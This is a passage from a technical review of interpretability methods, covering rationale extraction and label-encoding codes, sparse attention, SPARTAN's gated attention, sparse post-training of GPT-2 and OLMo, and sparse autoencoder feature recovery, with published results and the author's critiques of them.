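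REAL-X trains its predictor on inputs with random parts removed from the start, so the selector cannot learn to signal the label to it through the choice of inputs. On MNIST, REAL-X reached 93.8% accuracy with its own predictor and 86.7% under the check. It also selected the deciding variable x₁₁ in every case. Two radiologists ranked its explanations of chest X-rays best among four methods, with an average rank of 1.08. However, REAL-X selected more irrelevant variables. On one synthetic dataset, they made up 10.7% of its selections, compared with 1.3% for a version without random removal.

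Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) define the problem more generally in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. An explanation encodes the label if knowing which inputs it selected helps predict the label even after one knows their values. The full stop example meets this definition, because a full stop's value is always the same and only the decision to keep it is informative. Puli and colleagues also report that explanations written by large language models can encode labels.

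Passing the random-removal check does not prove that an explanation shows which words the model used. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations built only from a model's predicted label and statistics on how strongly each word is associated with each label. On film reviews, ten words per review were enough for 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X, above the cutoff below which a code would be suspected. A negative review usually contains a few words typical of negative reviews, and anyone who knows the prediction can pick those. EVAL-X detects signals that have no meaning in ordinary text, but it doesn't test whether a meaningful word affected the model's decision.

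### Why the lasso cannot do this

A lasso can select a proxy only if the proxy is already correlated with other variables or with the noise in the data. The analyst fixes the columns of X before fitting, and the lasso keeps or drops each column for all observations. It selects the same columns for positive and negative reviews, so the selection cannot reveal any particular review's label.

In a rationale model, the predictor receives z_t times the word, and z_t depends on the whole review. Training can therefore change how strongly that product correlates with the label. The irrepresentable condition does not cover this, because it assumes a covariance matrix that stays fixed during training. The failure can occur even if the words are independent, since the full stop in the example is independent of the label until the selector starts choosing words.

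A selector that had to keep the same positions in every input could not use its choice of positions to pass information to the predictor. But it would be of little use for reviews, where comments about aroma can appear anywhere. Sparse attention also chooses its inputs separately for each text, so it lacks this protection.

### Changing what the selector maximises

Several remedies add a penalty for selecting proxies. Invariant rationalization (INVRAT), for example, divides the data into groups and penalises selecting words whose relation to the label differs between groups. Whoever applies it has to know in advance which groups will expose the proxy.

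Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that such penalties are hard to calibrate. In the numerical example, the taste comments have an advantage of 0.20 bits over irrelevant words. A penalty below 0.20 bits leaves some of that advantage, so the selector can still move from irrelevant words to the taste comments. A penalty above 0.20 bits makes the taste comments worse than irrelevant words, so a selector that starts on the taste comments may move to irrelevant words instead of the aroma comments.

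Liu and colleagues (2023) propose a different criterion, based on d-separation, a rule for reading independence from a causal graph. Once the aroma comments are known, the taste comments add no information about the smell score, because the only path from them to the score runs through the aroma comments. The method, minimum conditional dependence (MCD), therefore searches for words that, once known, leave the remaining words with no further information about the label. Liu and colleagues prove that a selection separates the label from all other words in the graph if and only if it contains every direct cause of the label, provided that the label doesn't influence the text.

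In practice, MCD compares the predictor's output for the full review with its output for the rationale, and trains the selector to reduce the difference. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same. With exact probabilities, its average equals

(information in the full review) − (information in the rationale)

The first term does not depend on the selection, so minimising this difference is the same as maximising mutual information. Any improvement must therefore come from the training procedure. One likely reason is that MCD also trains the predictor on full reviews, so the predictor has to process ordinary text as well as the selector's output. In the experiment with biased selectors, MCD's F1 stayed between 61 and 63. But a perfect code would also reduce the divergence to zero, so the theorem about graphs does not rule out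 such a code.

The graph itself is also doubtful for these data. BeerAdvocate reviewers write the comments and give the scores, so the aroma comments and the smell score both reflect the reviewer's impression of the beer. If the aroma comments describe that impression imperfectly, the taste comments may still help predict the smell score even when the aroma comments are known.

Liu and colleagues (2024) judge a selection by the words it leaves out. Their method, maximising the remaining discrepancy (MRD), rewards a selection if removing the selected words changes the prediction. The table compares the three criteria, in bits, for the numerical example.

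| Selected words | Mutual information (high is good) | MCD: information missing from rationale (low is good) | MRD: information lost by removal (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant words | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Taste comments | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Aroma comments | 0.53 | 0 | 0.33 |

Only MRD gives the taste comments the same value as irrelevant words, so training doesn't push the selector towards them. MRD also discourages codes. It trains the predictor to recover the label from the remaining words and trains the selector to prevent this, so a hidden signal that helped the predictor would make the selector do worse on its own objective.

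Redundancy is a problem for MRD, as for other methods that remove one part at a time. If a reviewer praises the aroma twice, the selector may get no reward until it removes both sentences. MRD also trains the predictor on full reviews and on reviews with the rationale removed, but never on the rationale alone, so the original guarantee about excluded words doesn't apply to that predictor.

### Testing each selected word

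Causal rationalization (CR) removes selected words one at a time. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, give each selected word the score

max(0, P(correct label | rationale) − P(correct label | rationale without the word))

If removing a word lowers the label's predicted probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the word scores 0.3. The training objective rewards high scores for a random sample of the selected words, since testing every word would take too long. Under certain assumptions, including that the text contains everything relevant to the label, the score is a lower bound on the probability that the word is both necessary and sufficient for the label, given the other selected words.

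The predictor supplies both probabilities, so the score measures what the predictor uses. A full stop that carries the label would score close to 1, because removing it would reverse the prediction. The score works better for weaker proxies in the same rationale as the right words, since removing one of these proxies changes the prediction little.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding a comma or a full stop to the start of each training review as a proxy for the label. The mark matched the label 80% of the time. For aroma, the standard method selected 97.4% of the added marks and CR selected 37.9%. For palate, the figures were 55.7% and 3.0%. A method that differs from CR only in lacking the causal term selected 97.6% for aroma and 23.2% for palate. The term therefore helped a great deal, although CR still selected more than a third of the marks in the aroma reviews.

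### Using an attacker to find meaningless patterns

Liu and colleagues (2025) add a third network, an attacker, to deal with correlations that the selector creates. The attacker selects words from a review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can pick full stops from negative reviews. Training then teaches the predictor to assign each label a probability of 50% on whatever the attacker selects.

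Real praise can also occur in a negative review, and the attacker may select that too. Suppose a phrase appears in a share P₁ of positive reviews and P₂ of negative ones, and that the selector and the attacker pick it whenever they can. The predictor then learns to call it positive with probability

(P₁ + ½P₂) / (P₁ + P₂)

With P₁ = 0.9 and P₂ = 0.3, the formula gives 0.875, so the phrase remains strong evidence. For a full stop, which appears in every review, it gives 0.75. The attacker therefore weakens the code but does not eliminate it, and the selector can do better by switching to phrases that are rare in reviews with the opposite label.

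The attacker succeeded against a standard predictor in a large share of beer reviews. Against a predictor trained with the attacker, its success rate was around 50%. Some of the successes against the standard predictor may have come from real praise in negative reviews or real complaints in positive ones, so the success rate does not reflect only meaningless patterns.

### Overlap with human-marked words

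The table gives a rough comparison of the remedies on beer reviews with the original correlations. It shows F1 scores, averaged over repeated runs, when each method selected about 10% of the words. Liu and colleagues (2024) compiled the scores, taking those for INVRAT and Inter_RAT (which tries to adjust for common causes such as brand) from an earlier paper.

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
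|---|---|---|---|
| Standard selector and predictor | 60.0 | 43.5 | 52.4 |
| INVRAT | 36.2 | 40.1 | 39.5 |
| Inter_RAT | 54.6 | 51.1 | 40.2 |
| MCD | 63.9 | 65.8 | 53.1 |
| MRD | 65.7 | 68.1 | 63.5 |

Annotators marked about 18.5% of the words for appearance, so a method that selects 10% cannot score above about 70 on that aspect even if every selected word is right. MCD and MRD come close to this limit.

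The ranking makes the size of the improvement look much more certain than it is. The 2023 paper lists F1 scores of 23.6, 37.6 and 24.0 for the standard method, taken from an earlier comparison. When Liu and colleagues ran the standard method for the 2024 paper, it scored 60.0, 43.5 and 52.4. MCD's advantage on appearance shrank from about 40 points to 4, which suggests that implementation and tuning can matter more than the criterion.

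Chance also affects the scores, as the standard method's aroma score had a standard deviation of 21.7 across five runs. The attacker improved F1 in all nine beer comparisons, by 0.9 to 9.0 points, but these comparisons used a single random seed and the less correlated subsets of reviews. The consistency is encouraging, though the smaller gains could easily be noise.

Larger pretrained networks can make the standard method much worse. On the less correlated appearance reviews, its F1 fell from 72.3 with a small recurrent network to 14.7 with BERT, a pretrained transformer, while MCD's rose from 80.1 to 87.1. A more capable selector and predictor may develop a shared code more easily, but Liu and colleagues (2023) consider the cause unexplained and warn that results with pretrained models depend heavily on tuning.

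CR's results with BERT were more modest. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, its F1 was 28.0 for appearance (compared with 20.0 for the standard method), 39.0 for aroma (compared with 27.6) and 26.5 for palate (compared with 22.8).

### Agreement with people is not proof of use

Human marks show which words people consider relevant to the label, so they are evidence about what the label depends on. The 2025 paper accordingly presents rationale extraction as a way to explain the relation between text and label, not the output of a particular model. A high F1 against these marks doesn't show what the trained model uses.

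Suppose a selector always passes on the complete aroma sentence, but includes its full stop only when the review is positive. The selected text would overlap almost perfectly with the text people marked, even if the predictor used only the presence or absence of the full stop. Whether the selector includes the full stop might also depend on the taste comments. A sufficiency test would not reveal that the full stop is a code, because the rationale is enough for this predictor to make its prediction.

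Interventions could distinguish these cases. Replacing positive aroma words with negative ones while keeping the selection fixed would test whether the predictor uses them. Changing the taste comments in the original review and rerunning the selector would test whether the complete model depends on words outside the rationale.

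## Sparse attention and the tokens a model depends on

A rationale model selects words once, before its predictor runs, while sparse attention selects tokens repeatedly inside the network, because each token in each attention head reads from its own set of tokens. If nearly all the attention weights are exactly zero, the few nonzero weights might show which tokens the output depends on. As with rationales, the lasso's theorems apply here only by analogy.

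### Sparsemax and entmax

Softmax turns an attention head's scores z_i into weights by dividing each exp(z_i) by the sum of all of them. Sparsemax instead takes the weights p that lie closest to the scores, among all sets of non-negative weights that sum to one:

p = argmin ‖p − z‖²

The solution is p_i = max(0, z_i − t), where the threshold t makes the weights sum to one. The lasso shrinks uncorrelated variables in a similar way, but here the amount subtracted depends on the other scores. A compromise called 1.5-entmax uses p_i = max(0, z_i/2 − t)².

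| Score | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| −1 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

Sparsegen adjusts the degree of sparsity by dividing the scores by 1 − λ before applying sparsemax. With λ = 0.5, the weights in the table become 0.9, 0.1 and 0.

None of these functions adds a penalty to the training objective, so a network can still spread its attention out by giving all tokens similar scores. An L1 penalty on the attention weights would not prevent this, because the weights always sum to one and the penalty would be the same for every attention pattern.

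In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) compare sparse attention to L1 feature selection done separately for each input. They trained recurrent networks with sparsemax and gave the words with non-zero weights, as an unordered list, to a separate linear classifier. On IMDb film reviews, that classifier reproduced the network's prediction 93.2% of the time from about 13 words per review. With ten random words and a softmax network, the two agreed 67.3% of the time. The selected words are enough to guess the prediction, but the linear classifier learned its own rule for using them, and the network may have reached the same answer in another way.

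### Attention to states that mix many words

In these classifiers, attention acts on internal states, one for each word. A recurrent network that reads in both directions carries information from word to word, so each state can contain something about the whole text. In a transformer, earlier layers mix information between words.

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether sparse attention over such states still identifies a few influential words. They trained recurrent networks and small transformers on two sentiment datasets and one topic dataset. They measured a word's influence by the gradient, which shows how much the output changes when the word's input vector changes slightly, and separately by deleting the word.

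They measured how widely influence was spread on a scale from 0, where one word has all of it, to 1, where every word has the same amount. For the influence of words on a single state, the averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.93 with softmax and from 0.46 to 0.91 with sparsemax, so each state drew on many words with either method.

The next table shows the rank correlation between attention weights and gradient-based influence on the IMDb reviews.

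| Network | Influence of words | Influence of states |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, softmax | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Recurrent, sparsemax | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.44 | 0.92 |

Sparsemax made attention a better guide to the influential states, but a worse guide to the influential words in four of the six combinations of network and dataset. In the other two, the correlation for words rose, in one case from 0.25 to 0.45. When Meister and colleagues measured influence by deleting words instead of using gradients, the changes were small and went in both directions.

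They also conclude that the influence of words spreads out further as attention becomes sparser, but their figures suggest the opposite. A larger λ in sparsegen means sparser attention, and the correlations between λ and the spread of influence are negative, from −0.41 to −0.94. Influence apparently became somewhat more concentrated, although it remained spread over many words at every setting.

Sparse attention weights can mislead because a token's state can mix in information from other tokens. Suppose a head puts all its weight on the full stop at the end of a beer review. Earlier layers may have copied the comments about aroma into the full stop's state, so the output depends on words whose own weights are zero. Networks can also move information between states during training. When Meister and colleagues imposed very different attention weights on a trained recurrent network, its accuracy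 on IMDb dropped to 76%. A new network trained from the start to attend differently matched the original's 90%.

### One segment that fixes the label

Attention can also select the wrong part of the input without any mixing. Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, designed a task called selective dependence classification, in which the part that attention should select is known. Each input consists of several segments, usually nine. One foreground segment determines the label, and the others come from a background distribution unrelated to the label. A focus network scores each segment separately, softmax turns the scores into weights, and a classifier receives the weighted average of the segments. Focus is correct when the foreground segment has the highest score.

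They constructed three cases in which a model classified every input correctly but often focused on the wrong segment.

In one case with three classes, the focus network scored the foreground segments of two classes above the background and those of the third below it. The average for the third class was therefore mostly background, and the classifier learned to predict that class when the average looked like background. The focus network was correct only about 67% of the time. A simple focus function could have separated foreground from background perfectly, but training did not find it.

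In another case, also with focus of about 67%, the focus network could not represent such a function because it was linear and no straight line separated the foreground from the background. The classifier compensated for the focus network's mistakes.

The remaining case used a more powerful classifier, which learned to recover the label from an almost equal average of all nine segments before the focus network had learned anything useful. After that, there was little pressure to improve the focus, which ended at about 70%.

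These failures are about what the label truly depends on, but the weights are also a poor guide to what the model uses. In the first case, a foreground segment from the neglected class has almost no weight, but the output still depends on it, because replacing it with a foreground segment from another class would raise its score and change the answer.

Pandey and colleagues noticed that attention was usually spread out when focus was wrong, and tested whether sparser attention would help. The table shows the percentage of inputs with correct focus. In the photograph task, one picture shows a car, plane or bird, which determines the label, and the other eight pictures show something else. "Later averaging" means the model averages the output of the focus network's sixth layer instead of the pictures.

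| Attention | Photographs | Photographs, later averaging | Synthetic points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 79.8 | 86.2 | 77.8 |
| Softmax with a penalty on spread | 80.0 | 83.6 | 77.3 |
| Sparsemax | 91.4 | 85.5 | 77.1 |
| Spherical softmax (weights proportional to squared scores) | 91.1 | 91.3 | 71.8 |
| Hard attention (one segment only) | 87.6 | 86.5 | 12.1 |

Sparsemax helped a lot, but only in the first column. The penalty on spread made attention sparser without improving focus on the photographs. With later averaging, spherical softmax did best but was no sparser than ordinary softmax. Both gave noticeable weight to nearly five segments on average, so sparsity doesn't explain all of these improvements.

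The 12.1% for hard attention is probably an error. Pandey and colleagues report 97.3% accuracy for the same model, whose classifier receives only the selected segment. With three equally common classes and a background independent of the label, a model that selects the right segment 12% of the time can classify at most about 45% of inputs correctly.

### Gates and a penalty on paths

Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, use a penalty that counts edges directly and takes mixing into account. (This is Anson Lei, not the Tao Lei of the rationale paper.) SPARTAN is a transformer that predicts how a scene will change, with one token for each object. Token i has a query vector q_i, and token j has a key k_j and a value v_j, which is the information it passes on. For each pair, the model draws a gate that is either open or closed:

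A_ij = 1 with probability σ(q_i·k_j), otherwise 0

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The gate then multiplies the ordinary softmax weight w_ij:

h_i = Σ_j A_ij w_ij v_j

A smooth approximation to the random draw lets gradient descent train the gates. A token's gates can all close, whereas sparsemax always leaves the token at least one edge.

Counting open gates in each layer separately would miss indirect routes. If token 2 reads from token 1 in the first layer and token 3 reads from token 2 in the second, token 3 depends on token 1 although no gate connects them. For a network with L layers, SPARTAN therefore computes the path matrix

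Ā = (A^L + I) ⋯ (A² + I)(A¹ + I)

where A^l contains the gates of layer l. The identity matrix I is there because each token also keeps its own state from one layer to the next. Entry Ā_ij is the number of routes from token j to token i, and in this example the entry for tokens 3 and 1 is 1.

Lei and colleagues found that a fixed penalty was hard to set, because a heavy one closed every gate. They instead minimise the expected number of paths under a limit on the prediction loss:

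minimise E|Ā| subject to E[loss] ≤ τ

The limit τ is the loss of a fully connected model. To solve this, training alternates between adjusting the network's weights θ and a multiplier λ in

max over λ > 0, min over θ: E|Ā| + λ(E[loss] − τ)

Here λ multiplies the loss instead of the penalty, so a large λ means weak pressure towards sparsity. Training raises λ while the loss is above the limit and lowers it once the loss is below, so the model learns to predict first and loses edges later.

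The three-variable regression example shows why the limit matters. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and we look for the fewest variables whose expected squared error stays under a limit. With a limit between 1 and 1.8, the only pair that qualifies is x₁ and x₂. At 1.8, x₂ and x₃ qualify as well, and from about 2.9 the proxy x₃ is enough by itself. The sparsest solution is therefore sure to exclude this proxy only if the limit is strict. In a network, training also has to find the sparsest solution, and it isn't guaranteed to.

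A closed gate is weaker evidence than it looks that the model doesn't depend on a token. The gate's probability depends on that token's key, so changing the token can open the gate. Lei and colleagues intend this, because their graphs are local, meaning they describe which objects matter in the current state. Two billiard balls far apart have no edge between them, but moving one next to the other creates an edge. The published formula also applies the gate after softmax, so a token behind a closed gate still contributes to the softmax denominator and can slightly change the other tokens' weights.

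### Recovering the graph of a simulated world

In a simulator, the programmer knows which objects influence which. Lei and colleagues used a version of the game Pong and a physics simulator with balls, walls, ladders and cannons. They counted the edges on which the model's graph and the true graph disagreed. An ordinary transformer has no zero weights, so they dropped its weights below a threshold, chosen to give the best match to the true graph. This gave the transformer an advantage it would not have in practice.

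SPARTAN was wrong about 1.51 edges on average in Pong, compared with 6.37 for the transformer. In the physics simulator, the errors were 1.17 and 6.29. SPARTAN also predicted slightly better in both. On real traffic recordings, where the reference was human judgement about which vehicles mattered, the errors were 6.84 and 10.6, and the two models predicted about equally well.

Lei and colleagues also removed objects that did not influence the one being predicted. SPARTAN's prediction error changed much less than the transformer's. This is better evidence than the graphs alone because it tests the model's behaviour.

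*Learning Local Causal World Models with State Space Models and Attention* (Petri, Asprino and Gangemi, 2025) repeated the Pong experiment with and without the penalty, using a transformer and a state-space model. The state-space model processes sequences through a recurrent memory, and in this study it used attention only for interactions between objects.

| Model | Prediction error (× 10⁻⁴) | Wrong edges |
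|---|---|---|
| State-space, with penalty | 2.90 | 1.41 |
| State-space, without | 3.46 | 16.40 |
| Transformer, with penalty | 5.27 | 11.15 |
| Transformer, without | 5.34 | 16.81 |

Removing the penalty had little effect on prediction, but the models then connected every pair of objects, which made the graphs useless. Without the penalty, nothing pushes unnecessary gates to close, so an open gate is weak evidence that a model relies on the connected object.

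The penalised transformer's graph had 11.15 wrong edges, far more than the 1.51 that SPARTAN had on the same game with the same kind of penalty. Petri and colleagues wrote their own version because the original code was not public, and they suspect that differences in implementation explain the gap.

Both groups' training data included environments with altered physics, such as gravity on one side of the Pong field or a paddle that moves away from the ball. Such changes, which text rarely offers, break correlations that would otherwise let one object stand in for another.

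### When the sparsest model is the right one

Lei and colleagues do not prove that their gates find the true graph. In *Disentangling Dynamical Systems*, Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about hidden parameters, such as masses, friction and spring stiffness. Their model compresses a recorded trajectory into a few numbers, then uses SPARTAN to reproduce the trajectory from them. They give conditions under which each number must correspond to a single true parameter, though the numbers may come in a different order and their scales may be smoothly changed.

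The argument relies on mixed variables needing more edges. Suppose θ₁ affects only x₁ and θ₂ affects only x₂. A model could store the average of θ₁ and θ₂ and half their difference, and it would predict just as well. But x₁ and x₂ would then each depend on both stored numbers, which takes four edges instead of two, so a model restricted to the true number of edges can't store the variables this way.

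Sparsity separates a parameter from the rest if no other parameter influences everything it influences. For example, a particle might have separate friction for horizontal and vertical motion and be attached to a spring that pulls in both directions. Horizontal friction affects only horizontal motion, which the spring also affects, so the condition fails for horizontal friction. If the spring goes slack near the centre, horizontal friction is the only parameter affecting horizontal motion there, and the condition holds. Graphs of influence that change with the state can therefore identify parameters that a fixed graph cannot.

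Baumgartner and colleagues tested this particle and three other simulated systems with eight random seeds each. SPARTAN separated the parameters consistently in all four, while a method with a fixed graph did so only in the two where theory predicted it would. An ordinary transformer also did well on the bouncing-ball system, so the explicit penalty isn't always necessary.

The theorem assumes that the model reproduces the system exactly, uses no more edges than the real system, and has the right number of parameters. It also assumes that the parameters' effects vary enough to tell the parameters apart. These assumptions suit a deterministic physical system with continuous parameters, but they don't cover a language model reading words. The theorem also concerns the causes of the data, not what another trained network uses.

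### Making a finished language model sparse

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) adds SPARTAN's gates to trained language models. It then continues training to minimise the expected number of open gates, Σ σ(q_i·k_j), summed over all layers, with an upper limit on the loss close to its original value. This penalty counts edges instead of paths, so a token can still collect information from many others through several layers if few edges are needed.

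| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Loss limit | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Edges left | 0.22% | 0.44% |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the limits. Raising the loss by 0.02 lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 2%, and raising it by 0.04 lowers that probability by about 4%. In GPT-2, most tokens in most heads no longer read from any token.

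Draye and colleagues then looked for circuits, the sets of components that produce a particular behaviour. They used activation patching, which replaces one component's activations with those from an altered prompt that calls for a different answer, and measures how far the model's preference for the original answer falls. They ranked the components, kept the top ones, froze the rest, and counted how many they needed to preserve 90% of the preference.

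To copy a letter from a repeated sequence, the original GPT-2 needed 61 attention heads and the sparse version needed 9. Across all tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. The drop in edges is partly automatic, since a model with only 0.22% of its edges left can't have a large circuit. The drop in heads is more informative, because the remaining edges could have spanned many heads.

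Draye and colleagues trained two four-layer transformers to add two-digit numbers, a task where the right dependencies are obvious. One was trained with a penalty on edges from the start. Both added correctly. The ordinary model spread its attention over nearly all the digits, while the penalised one attended first to the digits it had to add and then, only when necessary, to the carry.

### What the original model used

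Barez and colleagues list the need for fine-tuning as the main limitation of attention-sparse training. For anyone who wants to understand the original model, a bigger problem is that fine-tuning produces a different one. The sparse model's edges are the right ones to examine when explaining that model, but equal loss doesn't guarantee that they also explain the original, as the sparse and dense thermometer models showed.

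Draye and colleagues say they aim to reorganise the computation, not to preserve it, and they measured how much of the original remained. On two tasks, the most important heads in the original and modified versions of GPT-2 overlapped by 40% to 50%. Individual edges overlapped by only 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads.

Both comparisons are hard to interpret. Two random sets of k heads from GPT-2's 144 share a fraction k/144 on average, which is 7% for sets of 10 but 42% for sets of 60. An overlap of 40% to 50% is therefore well above chance for small sets but close to chance for large ones. The comparison of edges used the largest attention weights in the original model, but a large weight doesn't necessarily carry much information. The original GPT-2 attends heavily to the first token regardless of the text, and this pattern largely disappears in the sparse version.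 The difference may partly explain the low overlap, which would then understate how similar the computations are.

The results still make it unlikely that post-training deletes unused edges and leaves the rest unchanged. The sparse edges are enough for nearly the same loss. They suggest where to look in the original model, but only interventions on that model can confirm that it uses the same edges.

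One such test would block the sparse model's edges in the original GPT-2 and check whether its answers change, then block all the other edges instead and check whether they stay the same. The replacement values should come from ordinary texts, since the original wasn't trained to handle missing information. Repeating the post-training with different random seeds would also help, because if two runs kept different edges for the same task, at most one could be a complete account of the original.

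Changing the prompts would test the weaker claim that both models depend on the same tokens, whatever routes they use. In one task, the model reads that Mary and John went to the park and that Mary gave a ball to someone, and it should answer "John". One could swap the names, repeat them or change their order, and compare how the two models' probabilities change. Draye and colleagues train the sparse model to match the original's outputs on ordinary text, but the two models could agree there while relying on different cues that usually occur together. The most useful prompts would therefore separate those cues.

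### Reading dependencies from gradients

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, argue that attention weights are the wrong place to look. They propose measuring how sensitive the output is to each input, which includes every route through the network. Their theorem concerns forecasting several numerical series from their past values. It says that an earlier value x is a direct cause of the next value y exactly when

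E[(∂ log p(y | past) / ∂x)²] > 0

In words, a small change in x, with the rest of the past held fixed, must sometimes change the predicted distribution of y. In the three-variable example, the best prediction is 2x₁ + 3x₂, so its derivative with respect to the proxy x₃ is zero despite the strong correlation. The theorem doesn't require a sparsity penalty or the irrepresentable condition.

The result assumes that the past window includes all the causes, and that there are no effects within a single time step, no hidden common causes that create false links, and no causal effects that exactly cancel. It also assumes that no inputs are exact duplicates, like the two thermometers. It describes the true distribution, which a trained transformer only approximates. In a real network almost no gradient is exactly zero, so someone still has to decide how many inputs to keep.

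Wang and colleagues tested the idea on simulated series with known causes, using a method related to gradients that passes relevance back from the output to the inputs. In deep transformers, attention weights revealed little about the causes. In single-layer transformers, the weights were much more accurate and agreed better with that method's results, as one would expect if mixing between layers is the problem.

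Gradients have limitations too when the input is text, because they measure the effect of tiny changes to a word's vector, while an actual edit replaces the whole word. They can also miss redundant words, as deleting one word at a time can.

Hidden common causes are another difficulty. As Wang and colleagues added hidden variables to their simulations, the transformers learned more false links, while traditional methods that favour sparse graphs were less affected. In beer reviews, brand can be a hidden common cause, so a model may use the taste comments to predict the smell score. Its gradients would then correctly show that its prediction depends on the taste comments, even though the smell score itself does not.

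## Whether sparse dictionaries recover a model's feature directions

The candidates so far have been words, sentences or objects that someone could list before training. Nobody has such a list for the features inside a network, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to learn a dictionary of directions as well as infer which few of them are present in each activation. Lasso theory applies directly to the inference step if the dictionary is already known, but learning the dictionary requires separate theorems.

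A sparse dictionary is trained to explain the activation vector itself, so a true dependency here is a feature that contributed to the vector. A latent is a proxy if it fires because of such features but doesn't match any one of them. Whether later layers use a feature is a separate question, and answering it requires intervention.

### Finding the active directions in a known dictionary

Suppose the columns of D are the correct feature directions, each of length one. An activation h is then Dz plus noise, and one can look for z by minimising

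½‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with no negative entries in z

This is a lasso in which the entries of h are the observations and the directions are the variables. Activations in Google's small model Gemma-2-2b have 2,304 entries, and a common SAE size is 16,384 latents, so there are about seven variables per observation. Each token has its own regression, but all of them use the same D. Since strengths cannot be negative, every sign in the irrepresentable condition is +1, and an inactive direction violates the condition only if its sum reaches +1.

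So many directions cannot all be perpendicular. For p directions in n dimensions, the coherence μ satisfies

μ ≥ √((p − n) / (n(p − 1)))

With p = 16,384 directions in n = 2,304 dimensions, the largest similarity between any two directions, μ, is at least 0.019. The coherence guarantee requires fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) active directions, so it covers at most 26, and only if μ is that low. For random directions, μ would be about 0.12, and the guarantee would cover four.

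These are worst-case figures. Wainwright's threshold, which describes typical behaviour for random variables, is much more generous.

| Basis of the calculation | Active directions covered |
|---|---|
| Coherence bound, best possible arrangement | 26 |
| Coherence bound, random directions | 4 |
| Wainwright's threshold, random directions | about 112 |

### A direction that combines two others

Now let d₁ and d₂ be two perpendicular features, and suppose the dictionary also contains the composite direction

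m = (d₁ + d₂)/√2

Regressing m on d₁ and d₂ gives coefficients of 1/√2 each. When both features are active, the sum in the irrepresentable condition is therefore √2, or about 1.41, and the condition fails.

The L1 penalty favors the composite because representing the activation d₁ + d₂ with the two true directions, each at strength 1, gives an L1 norm of 2, while using the composite alone gives √2. For every λ below √2, the lasso returns the composite with strength √2 − λ and leaves both true directions at zero. The noisy proxy's coefficient in the three-variable regression shrank with λ, but the composite is an exact combination of the true directions, so a lighter penalty does not weaken it. An L0 penalty also selects the composite, because it uses one latent instead of two. L1 still favors using the composite when the strengths are unequal. For 3d₁ + d₂, the true directions give an L1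 norm of 4, while the composite plus some d₁ gives 3.41.

When only d₁ is present, the composite's sum is 0.71 and it does not fire. It fires exactly when the two features occur together, so a person inspecting it would see a specific concept such as "red car". They could not tell from the activations alone whether the model treats red cars as a unit or only adds "red" to "car".

### Whether large dictionaries must violate the condition

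A dictionary with many more directions than dimensions can satisfy the irrepresentable condition when few directions are active. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) therefore goes too far in saying that such dictionaries "necessarily" violate it. With one active direction, only a duplicate can break the condition. With 26 or fewer, the condition would hold for every combination of active directions in a dictionary that reached the lowest possible coherence. In a random dictionary of this size, it would usually hold for a hundred active directions.

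The condition becomes harder to meet as more directions are active. With 200 active at once in the random dictionary, about ten of the inactive directions would have sums above 1.

High coherence doesn't settle the matter either. Chaudhry and colleagues built a synthetic dictionary in which the typical similarity between directions is 0.9, and they say that it violates the condition. If every pair had a similarity of exactly 0.9, the sum with 16 active directions would be

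16 × 0.9 / (1 + 15 × 0.9) ≈ 0.993

The condition would hold, but with so little room to spare that small departures from equal similarity could break it.

Learned dictionaries give stronger support to their view. They trained a TopK SAE, which keeps only the largest activations, on Llama 3.1 8B, and some of its latents had a similarity of 1.000 to each other. A duplicate of an active latent has a sum of 1, which violates the condition. However, these duplicates came from training the SAE, and the model's own features may be much less alike.

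### What a one-step encoder can do

An SAE's encoder computes one weighted sum per latent, adds a bias and sets small or negative results to zero, rather than solving a lasso for every token. In the simplest version, the weighted sum is the projection of h onto the latent's direction, and other active features interfere with it.

If feature directions are random and every active feature has strength 1, this disturbance has a standard deviation of about √(k/n) when k features are active. With 26 active features it is 0.11, so a cutoff of ½ separates active from inactive latents almost perfectly. With 200 it is 0.29, and the same cutoff would turn on about 725 latents that should be off and miss nine that should be on. A trained encoder can do better than plain projection, but even a perfect dictionary does not guarantee that an SAE detects the right features.

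### Splitting, absorption and hedging

When the dictionary is learned as well, training can create composite directions wherever they lower the training loss. This is clearest when features form a hierarchy, as when a model has perpendicular features for "dog" and "golden retriever" and the second occurs only with the first.

| Dictionary | Fires on another dog | Fires on a golden retriever | L1 cost for the retriever |
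|---|---|---|---|
| True features | "dog" | "dog" and "retriever" | 2 |
| With absorption | "dog" | composite of both | 1.41 |

In feature absorption, the latent for a specific feature, such as "golden retriever", also includes the direction of the general feature "dog", and the "dog" latent stops firing on golden retrievers. The "dog" latent still points in the right direction, but its failure to fire on golden retrievers looks arbitrary. In feature splitting, latents that each combine "dog" with a particular breed replace the "dog" latent altogether.

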